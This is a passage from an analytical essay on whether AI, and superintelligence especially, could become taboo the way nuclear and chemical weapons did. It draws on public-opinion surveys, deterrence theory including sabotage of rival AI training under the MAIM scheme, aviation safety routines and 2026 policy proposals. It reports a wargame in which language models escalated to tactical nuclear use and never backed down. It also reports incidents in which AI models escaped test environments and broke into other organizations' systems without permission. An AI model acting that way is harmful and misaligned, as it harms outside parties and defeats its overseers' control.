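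A larger, later study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), used the same scenario but varied the number of soldiers at risk. The researchers surveyed 2,957 Americans online in the autumn of 2024, with equal numbers of men and women and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some participants read that 100 soldiers would die if the ground war went on, and others read that 40,000 would. Others were given no number and read only that the war was causing political trouble at home. The table gives the main results of both studies.

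| Survey | American soldiers saved | Weapon | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who chose the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20,000 | nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| 2015 | 20,000 | conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| 2015 | 20,000 | nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| 2024 | no number given | nuclear | 100,000 | 14% |
| 2024 | no number given | nuclear | 2 million | 15% |
| 2024 | 40,000 | nuclear | 100,000 | 50% |
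| 2024 | 40,000 | nuclear | 2 million | 36% |

*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* repeats Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that most Americans do not treat first use of nuclear weapons as taboo when someone has provoked them and soldiers' lives are at stake. Raising the number of civilian deaths twentyfold reduced support for the nuclear strike by only eight percentage points. About 60% said they would approve of the deadlier strike, more than would have chosen it themselves.

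The 2024 results fit the realist prediction even better, because support climbs as the gain climbs. More than a fifth of respondents would have used a nuclear weapon to save just 100 soldiers. (Each figure comes from only about 200 people, so it could easily be off by seven points, but the trend runs through ten separate groups.)

Some of the opposition to nuclear use in these results also reflects conviction. In 2015 the conventional strike killed exactly as many people as the nuclear one but was eleven points more popular, so roughly one person in nine seems to have objected to the nuclear weapon as such. In 2024, about 70% of all choices went to the ground war, and many people explained theirs by saying that killing civilians is wrong or that nuclear weapons are evil. The simplest reading is that people's aversions differ in strength, and that each rise in the number of soldiers at risk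 outweighs the aversion of a few more people. The average American has an *s* above zero, but a large enough risk to soldiers can outweigh it.

Another result in the study is a problem for the realist view. Late in the survey, all participants saw the same three options: the ground war, a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million. Among those who had first considered the smaller strike, 32% now chose one of the two nuclear options, compared with 40% of those who had first considered the larger strike. Both groups faced identical gains and losses, so participants were not simply weighing these against each other. One said that killing 100,000 people seemed "kind of like a bargain" next to killing 2 million. An adviser who wanted a president to use a nuclear weapon could exploit this effect by presenting a much deadlier plan first.

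Support for a nuclear strike also depended a good deal on the respondent's temperament, though a realist would expect it to depend on the war. The researchers asked eight questions, on topics including the death penalty, belief in Hell, and whether some people deserve to suffer. People who gave punitive answers to at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people who gave one or none.

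### What the surveys leave out

In all of these experiments, the target had no nuclear weapons, so respondents could ignore retaliation. This makes the experiments a good test of conviction but a poor guide to a war with Russia. Inkstick's *Left Unresolved Part II* describes a survey in two countries about four ways NATO might use nuclear weapons against Russia in Europe, some only as demonstrations and some in response to a Russian nuclear explosion. Support for them never rose above 24%. Fear could explain the low support, and so could a stronger aversion to nuclear use among Europeans.

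Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that the scenarios are artificial because they leave out real political stakes. They instead tested reactions to Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, think that the two kinds of survey measure different things. An ordinary poll measures considered opinions, while a scenario with dying soldiers measures emotional reactions. On this view, neither is the true one. But a real crisis would be much more like the scenario, and a taboo that works only in calm discussion would provide little restraint.

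People also seem able to hold both attitudes at once. Sukin and colleagues surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found broad support for both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament, often among the same people. They cite an earlier finding that 65% of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the treaty that bans them. Many of those Americans must also be among the large share who would support bombing Iran.

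If people reject nuclear strikes because they think them immoral, moral arguments should influence them. Sagan and Valentino tested this by giving people arguments for and against a nuclear strike together, as in a public debate. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that legal and moral arguments had little effect. The most persuasive argument for restraint was a warning about precedent, which is the realists' long-range fear. People who read that an American strike might encourage others to attack the United States or its allies became less willing to support one, and counter-arguments did not restore their support.

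The chemical taboo is harder for realists to explain. In *The lesser evil?* (2023), 2,350 Americans and Britons correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and less discriminate than chemical ones, yet they were more averse to chemical strikes. In a follow-up, people tended to associate chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states", and nuclear weapons with modern powers. Fear and low usefulness don't easily explain the stronger aversion to chemical strikes. It looks like stigma, and it follows the reputation of the weapons' owners more closely than the number of people the weapons kill.

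Joshua Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, describes experiments in the United States and India in which he varied the country that used the nuclear weapon. Respondents supported nuclear use by an ally or partner at least as much as use by their own government, and between 37% and 54% approved of the foreign strikes. A leader who expected a third or a half of a friendly country to approve would have less public disgust to fear, and so a smaller *F*.

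### Whether leaders are different

Defenders of the nuclear taboo reply that the surveys measure public opinion, not the beliefs of the leaders who would decide whether to launch a nuclear strike.

There is some evidence that elites and the public differ in their support for using nuclear and chemical weapons. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments with ordinary Americans and a group of US military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. So were members of the public who knew a lot about nuclear weapons or thought the issue important. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports substantial gaps for both kinds of weapon.

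This is good news about the people near the decision, but it doesn't show that they hold a taboo. An officer may be reluctant because her professional training has taught her that nuclear attacks are unacceptable, which would be internalization much as Finnemore and Sikkink describe it. Or she may be reluctant because she knows better than the average voter how nuclear wars escalate. Logan's link between knowledge and reluctance is consistent with either explanation.

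The reply is also hard to reconcile with the history of the taboo, since Eisenhower and Nixon held back partly because they feared voters' reactions. If voters would have supported nuclear use, that source of restraint was weaker than the two presidents believed, and a future president might learn this from polling. *Atomic Responsiveness*, an experiment by Michal Smetana and colleagues (2025) on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials, finds that public opinion can push decision-makers toward or away from nuclear use, but the effect was uneven. On one question, poll results swayed British officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

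A collapse of public restraint would be most worrying in Russia, because its government has repeatedly threatened nuclear use since 2022. No such collapse has happened so far. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a survey experiment in which Russian support for using nuclear weapons against NATO stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not impede the models. Their training data almost certainly included a great deal of writing about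 the taboo, so it seems that a system can learn about a norm without being restrained by it. But the games favoured escalation, because each ended with a winner and a random mechanism sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. No humans played under the same rules, and the models had no cities to lose. The result is therefore little evidence of whether human leaders have an inhibition against using nuclear weapons. It does suggest that a government could not count on such an inhibition if it handed these decisions to similar models.

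### Gas in Syria and Ukraine

Syrian forces kept using gas after their government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In October 2017, a joint panel of the United Nations and the OPCW, the organization that oversees the convention, held the Syrian government responsible for releasing the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April. After Russia vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate, the OPCW set up its own team. In January 2023, that team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria denied all the accusations.

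The official findings on Ukraine are less complete. In May 2024, the US State Department determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and had used riot-control agents as weapons. That November, the OPCW reported that laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench, but it had no mandate to say who had used the gas. The convention bans the use of tear gas in warfare, though police may use it. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chloropicrin had become widespread. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

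Realists could have predicted both cases. Syria gassed rebels and civilians who had no gas. Russia, according to the State Department, was probably trying to drive soldiers out of fortified positions, the same purpose for which General Waitt recommended gas against Japanese caves. Two members of the convention used gas once it was useful and the victims could not retaliate with it.

The denials, which Price would cite as a sign that the norm had survived, may only have been attempts to avoid punishment. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017 after Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France after Douma, so the Syrian government had good reason to lie whatever it thought of gas. Russia's denials are somewhat better evidence, because no country is going to attack Russia for using tear gas. Even so, a government that doesn't object to gas may still deny using it because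 it expects others to object.

Violators have used gases that also have civilian uses: chlorine purifies water, chloropicrin fumigates soil, and police use tear gas. These are poor weapons compared with nerve agents, but a government can explain them away. It seems likely that the prohibition pushed violators towards substances they could deny, although the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun shows that this sometimes failed. If so, the norm still affects how governments break it and spares some people from sarin, but this is far from internalized restraint.

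Other states' reactions are better evidence that the chemical weapons taboo still has force than the denials of use are. In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, a step they had never taken against any member. The suspension came eight years after Syria joined and four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack.

### Deterrence for superintelligence

If the realists are right about gas and nuclear weapons, even the two best examples of weapons restraint depend on the ability to retaliate. Restraint on developing superintelligence would then need standing threats, and it would last as long as those threats were credible.

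Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed such a scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, as Hatz (2025) summarizes it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, no power will dare to make a unilateral bid for dominance if each power's AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack.

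Under this scheme, each power would watch the others' largest AI projects. If a rival seemed to be racing for superintelligence, the others would try to stop it, first by covertly tampering with its training runs, then by cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of its data centers, and as a last resort by bombing them. A government that foresees this has little reason to start. Sabotage raises the expected penalty in the inequality and also shrinks the gain, because the project probably fails. None of the governments needs to believe that superintelligence is wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in something like this position, even if they have not recognized it.

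The main objection to MAIM is that a state would have to carry out its threat on a guess. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM it has to strike before the dangerous system exists. Let *q* be a rival's estimate of the chance that a project will produce a decisive advantage, *L* the rival's loss if it does, and *C* the rival's loss from attacking the project, including the risk of war. Attacking makes sense only when *qL* is greater than *C*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 100 and *C* is 30, so that attacking makes sense only if *q* is above 30%. A government that keeps its rivals' estimate at 25% can build superintelligence undisturbed, while another could lose a data center meant for weather forecasts and chatbots because a nervous neighbour put the chance at 35%. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy stress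 how hard AI is to detect and how uncertain its development is, and both make *q* harder to estimate. If *C* includes a real chance of nuclear war, many governments would also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

Nuclear deterrence does not even clearly support MAIM, because it has also been used to support a conflicting approach. Hatz describes a proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues, also borrowed from the Cold War, in which powers would threaten to retaliate for attacks on their essential AI infrastructure so that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully. MAIM depends on data centers being open to attack, while this proposal tries to protect them. If it succeeded, states would have no exposed data centers to threaten under MAIM.

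### Whether fear can turn into conviction

Threats might still be useful as a first stage. Fear of retaliation helped keep gas off the battlefields of the Second World War, though people later remembered only the restraint. In a study Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. MAIM could create the same sense of vulnerability, but Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

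Syria is the counterexample, since its government disarmed under threat but still dropped chlorine. The difference may be what people in each government already believed. Some British and American generals and politicians had disliked gas for decades, so fear protected an existing conviction and gave it time to spread. A government in which nobody minds the forbidden act will mostly respond to threats by hiding it.

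It also matters how fast the temptation grows. Unlike the temptation to use poison gas, the temptation to build superintelligence rises as computer chips improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government's aversion to building superintelligence starts at 2 and its expected gain at 10, so that threats from others have to cover a gap of 8. If the aversion grows by 0.5 a year and the gain stays the same, others must keep up the threats for sixteen years. If the gain also grows by 0.3 a year, they must keep them up for forty. If the gain grows by 0.5 or more, they can never stop.

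The argument about precedent, which reduced Americans' support for nuclear strikes the most, may not apply to AI either. It depends on a country that uses a nuclear weapon still facing others that could do the same. A government racing for superintelligence may expect its lead to be permanent, and would then have no reason to worry about the precedent it sets.

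## The view that AI calls for safety routines, not a taboo

Conscience and fear can both explain why governments leave weapons unused. Most AI is not a weapon, though, and some writers think that people who want it to be safe should study airlines and power stations instead of arsenals. An airline pilot goes through a checklist before take-off, even when no inspector is around, because it is part of flying properly. She doesn't think flying is wicked, and fear of a fine is not her main reason for checking. She has internalized a restraint on how she flies, not on whether she flies.

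### What AI and nuclear weapons do not share

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the same differences come up repeatedly in them. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Private companies dominate AI, but governments ran nuclear research in its early years. Inspectors could easily miss a piece of software, whereas uranium is a physical substance that gives off radiation. AI also develops faster and less predictably. Experts still disagree about its risks, while the destruction of Hiroshima gave governments a shared idea of the nuclear danger.

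Most of these differences make AI hard to inspect, which matters for a treaty but has little to do with stigma. Two directly affect whether a taboo can form. People are unlikely to feel disgust at something they use every day at work, and they can hardly agree to shun a danger if they disagree about whether it exists.

The breadth of AI's uses does not by itself rule out a taboo, however, because chemicals are also used throughout the economy. Water companies handle chlorine under ordinary safety rules, while most of the world abhors its use as a weapon. The objection is therefore strong against a taboo on AI as a whole and much weaker against a taboo on particular uses. For a taboo on developing superintelligence, its strength is somewhere in between, since the same research may also produce better medicines.

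Hatz gives the critics another reply, that an analogy can teach something without being a close match. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. Rivals will probably reject an AI agreement that locks in someone else's advantage, whether or not AI resembles nuclear technology. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't support predicting an AI taboo from the nuclear one, because that prediction requires similar causes. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups, none of them about the nuclear taboo.

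### Techniques, capabilities and jet engines

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks regulators should focus on what AI systems can do. *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman's (2026) review of Maas's book, reports that Maas is sceptical of banning techniques, meaning particular ways of building AI, because they are either dual-use or don't correspond neatly to any harm. The same training method could produce a translator or a program that hacks into banks.

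Plant breeding shows how a rule against one technique can push people towards another that is not obviously safer. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), legislators tried to calm public fears about health by targeting crops altered with recombinant DNA. Breeders responded by shifting towards mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes.

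Rules based on training compute have a related weakness, because a model's capability no longer depends so closely on how much compute was used to train it. A developer can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it works on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several proposals to regulate a system's capabilities instead of its training compute.

Maas accepts some prohibitions. He finds that red lines have worked better in the past than bans on techniques, provided that someone can specify the harm. A red line against AI in nuclear command and control seems to be gaining support. Chesterman goes further than Maas, because he thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety, and that the main gap is the lack of red lines against AI that nobody could control or contain. His position on superintelligence is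 fairly close to Miotti's.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks it is too early for such lines and has compared them with banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody could have written a sensible rule about jet safety then. No jet aircraft flew until 1939, and none carried airline passengers until 1952. Engineers learned to make jets safe by building them and sometimes losing them. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal split from fatigue.

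The comparison assumes that people will survive the first failure and learn from it. Engineers could learn from the Comet crashes, which killed 56 people, but campaigners against superintelligence fear a first failure that nobody survives. LeCun's choice of date also assumes that there is plenty of time. If superintelligence is only a few years away, as Miotti fears, 1938 is the better comparison.

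Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied to Miotti in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from today's systems, so the only effective ban would stop all related research. That would sacrifice benefits too, because an AI system that could design a deadly virus might also design the vaccine. He notes that cars kill more than a million people a year, which societies accept because driving is so convenient. Kaplan wants government standards, testing and approval, as in aviation and nuclear energy, and limits on what people may do with AI.

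His argument relies on the claim that AI systems have no goals of their own, so rules for the people using them are enough. Recent incidents make this harder to accept. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. In OpenAI's case, a model broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. Kaplan says the model was only trying to complete its assigned task. He may be right, but a rule about permitted uses doesn't cover a break-in that nobody chose.

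### How a rule becomes a habit in the cockpit

Airline pilots have internalized at least one rule that regulators first forced on them. In September 1974, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in fog short of the runway at Charlotte, North Carolina, killing 72 of the 82 people on board. Investigators heard the pilots chatting about politics and used cars on the cockpit recording of the approach, and blamed the crash on poor cockpit discipline.

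In 1981, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during taxi, take-off and landing, and at most other times below 10,000 feet. The restraint was external at first, because pilots who ignored the rule risked a fine or the loss of their licence.

Airlines then wrote the rule into their manuals, and instructors insisted on it in simulators, where pilots must regularly pass tests to keep working. Pilots who began their careers after 1981 learned to fly airliners only under this rule.

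The industry also needed to hear about mistakes that did not end in a crash. In December 1974, a TWA jet flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same error and narrowly avoided a crash, but only United's pilots had heard about it. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation normally escape a penalty. Pilots and other aviation workers now send roughly 100,000 reports a year, with details that inspectors could not have collected.

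Professional pride explains much of the remaining compliance. Inspectors rarely sit in the cockpit, and investigators normally listen to recordings only after an accident, so *p* in the inequality is tiny. Most pilots seem to follow the rule anyway, because a colleague who gossips during a landing looks like an amateur. Finnemore and Sikkink expect professional training to produce this kind of internalization. Pilots still break the rule sometimes. In 2009, twenty-eight years after the FAA introduced it, a crew chatted during its approach to Buffalo, New York, before a crash that killed 50 people.

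Flying became about forty times safer over these decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of MIT calculated that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, compared with one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and cockpit warning systems account for much of the improvement, so nobody can say how much this one rule contributed.

Restraint was easier for pilots to internalize than it would be for AI developers. A pilot who breaks the rule gains a few minutes of conversation, which even a weak aversion outweighs, and is on board if the aircraft crashes. A company that skips a safety test could gain a lead worth billions, while strangers might suffer most of the harm.

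Aviation also had more time. Seven years passed between the Charlotte crash and the rule, and the habit then took a generation of pilots to spread. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree who takes a full day to say hello. He writes that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies.

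Several works in Hatz's review try to adapt the rules for aviation and nuclear power to AI. One idea, which its supporters call affirmative safety, comes from reactor regulation. A developer would have to show in advance that certain risks stayed below a fixed threshold, so a regulator would not have to prove the system dangerous. Another proposal would let private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, while a government body tested the models themselves. A third would have companies decide before anything goes wrong which events they must report. Hatz finds these works quite optimistic, but they also concede that AI systems are hard to see into and that their safety goals may be ambiguous, which makes a threshold much harder to set than for a reactor.

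### Two American plans from 2026

In June 2026, Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential but must meet binding safety rules because they can cause mass harm. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also proposed fines that would be based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, not only on whether they build it. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he wants companies to slow down.

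*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes rules that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work within each company, with nearly the same access as employees. The law would also moderate progress across the industry and set a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, possibly through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.

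Anthropic already makes each new model wait 14 days before it does such research. It has also postponed its next model's training from November to January to improve its own security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

The other plan is already in effect, though it is not legally binding. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord has nothing to do with a ban on superintelligence.

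Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor to check them again, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December, none of which is for completing the audits. The companies are to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

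The table compares the two plans with the system that taught pilots to keep quiet.

| | Airline safety | White House accord | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | law, with fines and loss of licence | voluntary | law |
| Outside checks | government inspectors and examiners | an auditor that each company hires | government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company |
| Reports of trouble | to a confidential national system | to a committee of the company's board | serious incidents disclosed by law |
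| Government power to stop | can ground aircraft | none | can block release and training |

In aviation, safety routines were compulsory before they became habitual, whereas the accord's supporters hope AI companies will form the habit without compulsion. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, more modestly called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). According to the accord's text, the measures may eventually become law.

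Amodei signed the accord, but two months later he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects could endanger the public. Commercial pressure gives every signatory some reason to defect.

Amodei thinks professional pride can improve behaviour without a law. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This pressure resembles the loss of respect a careless pilot suffers among colleagues, but it acts on companies, which most theories of weapons taboos ignore. However, the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and this pressure works best on practices that are easy to copy.

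### A routine that never forbids anything

Every measure in the accord presupposes that the companies will train and release their models. Auditors check whether the controls are working, but they have no mandate to question whether a model should exist. A company could therefore keep every promise in good faith and still build superintelligence, so the accord offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks nobody can yet build it safely.

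Safety routines can also decay while everyone follows them. From 1981, engineers on the American space shuttle programme sometimes found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. They reviewed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe landing made it easier to accept the next time. In January 1986, after twenty-four successful flights, a seal failed on a cold morning and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On her account, the managers followed the proper procedures and used them to approve one exception after another.

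Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company will accept a 1% chance of a serious accident, and that each time it makes an exception to its safety routines and nothing goes wrong, its managers become willing to accept a risk one-tenth higher than before. After ten such exceptions they will accept a 2.6% chance, though no single decision looked reckless. Incidents in which models get out of their test environments and do little damage could have this effect on the people who supervise the models.

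Defenders of routines can reply that a good routine includes a duty to stop. Airlines generally tell pilots to break off a landing and circle round if the aircraft is too fast or badly lined up near the ground. The pilot loses only a few minutes and some fuel. But the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies aviation accidents, found that crews broke off only about 3% of the approaches they should have abandoned under their own rules. Pilots rarely follow this rule, although they did learn to stop chatting. People close to a goal are poor judges of whether to give it up, and a company near the end of an expensive training run would have the same problem.

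A duty to stop is more reliable when someone other than the operator decides when it applies. In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. It ordered the plant to shut down, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. Amodei's outline would give the government a comparable power over AI training, and his waiting period would impose a short stop automatically. The accord contains neither measure. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that leaves the judgement to the people who most want to continue.

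Routines and prohibitions could also apply to different uses of AI. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes governing most uses through standards, audits and liability, and reserving capability thresholds, staged release and kill-switches for extreme ones. Affirmative safety is a routine that could even become a prohibition in practice, since no company would get a licence to build a superintelligent system if none could demonstrate that it would stay under control. Stuart Russell interpreted the 2025 statement on superintelligence in much the same way.

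A company that failed to get a licence would still have its chips, researchers and reasons for wanting superintelligence, and it could lobby for an easier test while it waited. Under a taboo, its researchers would not want to apply for a licence.

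## Whether there is a single act to forbid

People can refuse to do something only if they can tell when they would be doing it. An officer ordered to launch a nuclear missile knows what the order means, but an engineer who speeds up the software that trains AI models, and even her employer, may not know whether she is helping to build superintelligence. Many people who doubt that AI could become taboo start from this difference, and a well-known theory of restraint supports them.

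### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling considered why the two sides in Europe kept gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, even though they couldn't negotiate a limit. They could have followed many other rules, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have made more sense than a complete ban. But each side had to guess which rule the other had in mind. They could settle on "no gas" without talking because it avoided the questions that "some gas" raised about how much, where and in what circumstances.

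Schelling called a solution of this kind a focal point. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone they couldn't contact. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. People pick noon because they expect others to pick it, even though it is no better than one o'clock.

Simple rules are also easier to keep. Suppose two armies tacitly allow each other 100 gas shells a week, and one fires 110. It may have miscounted, and its enemy will probably not escalate the war over ten shells, so the limit rises to 110 and later perhaps to 130. If the rule is "no gas", the first shell breaks it and everyone knows it. In the inequality, a bright line raises *p*, the chance that others detect a breach. It also protects *s*, because nobody can persuade himself that he is still just inside the rule.

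Tannenwald argues that focal points are not natural, even one that seems as obvious as a ban on nuclear attacks. Which line stands out depends on the culture and politics of the people looking for one. On her account, people had to create the line between conventional and nuclear weapons and then defend it, sometimes precariously, as engineers built smaller bombs. In 1958 Lieutenant General James Gavin, who promoted small nuclear weapons within the US military, still expected them to become conventional because of their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling.

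Schelling would have accepted much of this. He wrote in 1960 that atomic weapons were different because of a powerful tradition that they were different. Tannenwald complains that Schelling never traced how the tradition arose.

The line between nuclear and conventional weapons has little to do with how much they destroy. In 1961 the US Army began deploying the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that a few soldiers could fire from a jeep, with a blast equal to 10 or 20 tons of TNT. In April 2017 an American aircraft dropped a conventional bomb with a blast of about 11 tons on a tunnel complex in Afghanistan. Nobody accused the United States of breaking the nuclear taboo, though firing a Davy Crockett at the same tunnels would have broken it.

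Politicians have sometimes used laws to defend the line. In 1993 the US Congress barred the Department of Energy from research that "could lead to" the production of new nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. Supporters feared that such weapons would blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional war. Officials later complained that the vague wording discouraged scientists from legitimate work, and Congress repealed the ban in 2003. Treaties have also reinforced the line. Groups of neighboring countries have declared their regions free of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have promised not to use them against most states that lack them. Tannenwald points out that each agreement adds another forum in which a government would have to justify a nuclear attack.

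This history is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw a line between permitted and forbidden AI, because the line between nuclear and conventional weapons wasn't obvious to everyone at the start either. But that line follows a physical difference. Every nuclear weapon, however small, gets its energy from atomic nuclei, and no conventional weapon does. Campaigners had to persuade governments to care about this difference, but they never had to argue about whether a particular bomb was nuclear.

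### A moment and a process

The nuclear line also applies only to attacks. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear weapons in tests without crossing it.

Most proposals for AI would forbid development rather than use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports on a British attempt to ban the development of superintelligence. The ban's advocate warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". A rule about use would not satisfy these campaigners because they fear that a superintelligent system would act on its own. A warhead does nothing until someone fires it, but once such a system exists, there may be no later decision for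 a taboo to prevent.

A nuclear or chemical attack happens at a particular moment, while AI development can take years. Biologists had a similar difficulty with human embryos, which also develop gradually. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a fourteen-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. At about that age a faint band called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee could have defended other limits, but this one was easy to apply because, as Warnock later remarked, everyone can count to fourteen.

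Britain made the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab law in 1990, and scientists followed it in many countries where no law required them to. For decades they gave up little, since nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, reached about thirteen days and stopped because of the rule. By 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research had taken work past the limit off its list of forbidden research. So a limit set partway through a gradual process can hold even when researchers would learn something by crossing it, though scientists began pressing to move this one almost as soon as they could reach it.

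AI development has no equivalent of the primitive streak in embryo research, and nobody can measure a model's progress towards superintelligence in days. A law against developing superintelligence needs some other sign that a developer has gone too far.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas tried to specify such signs in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which they introduced on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is still a useful test of whether anyone can put the prohibition into words. It would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with traits that might lead to it, and pause the training of any model above a set amount of compute.

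The Sanders bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first as AI that outperforms people in most fields or at most mental tasks. The second is AI that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so.

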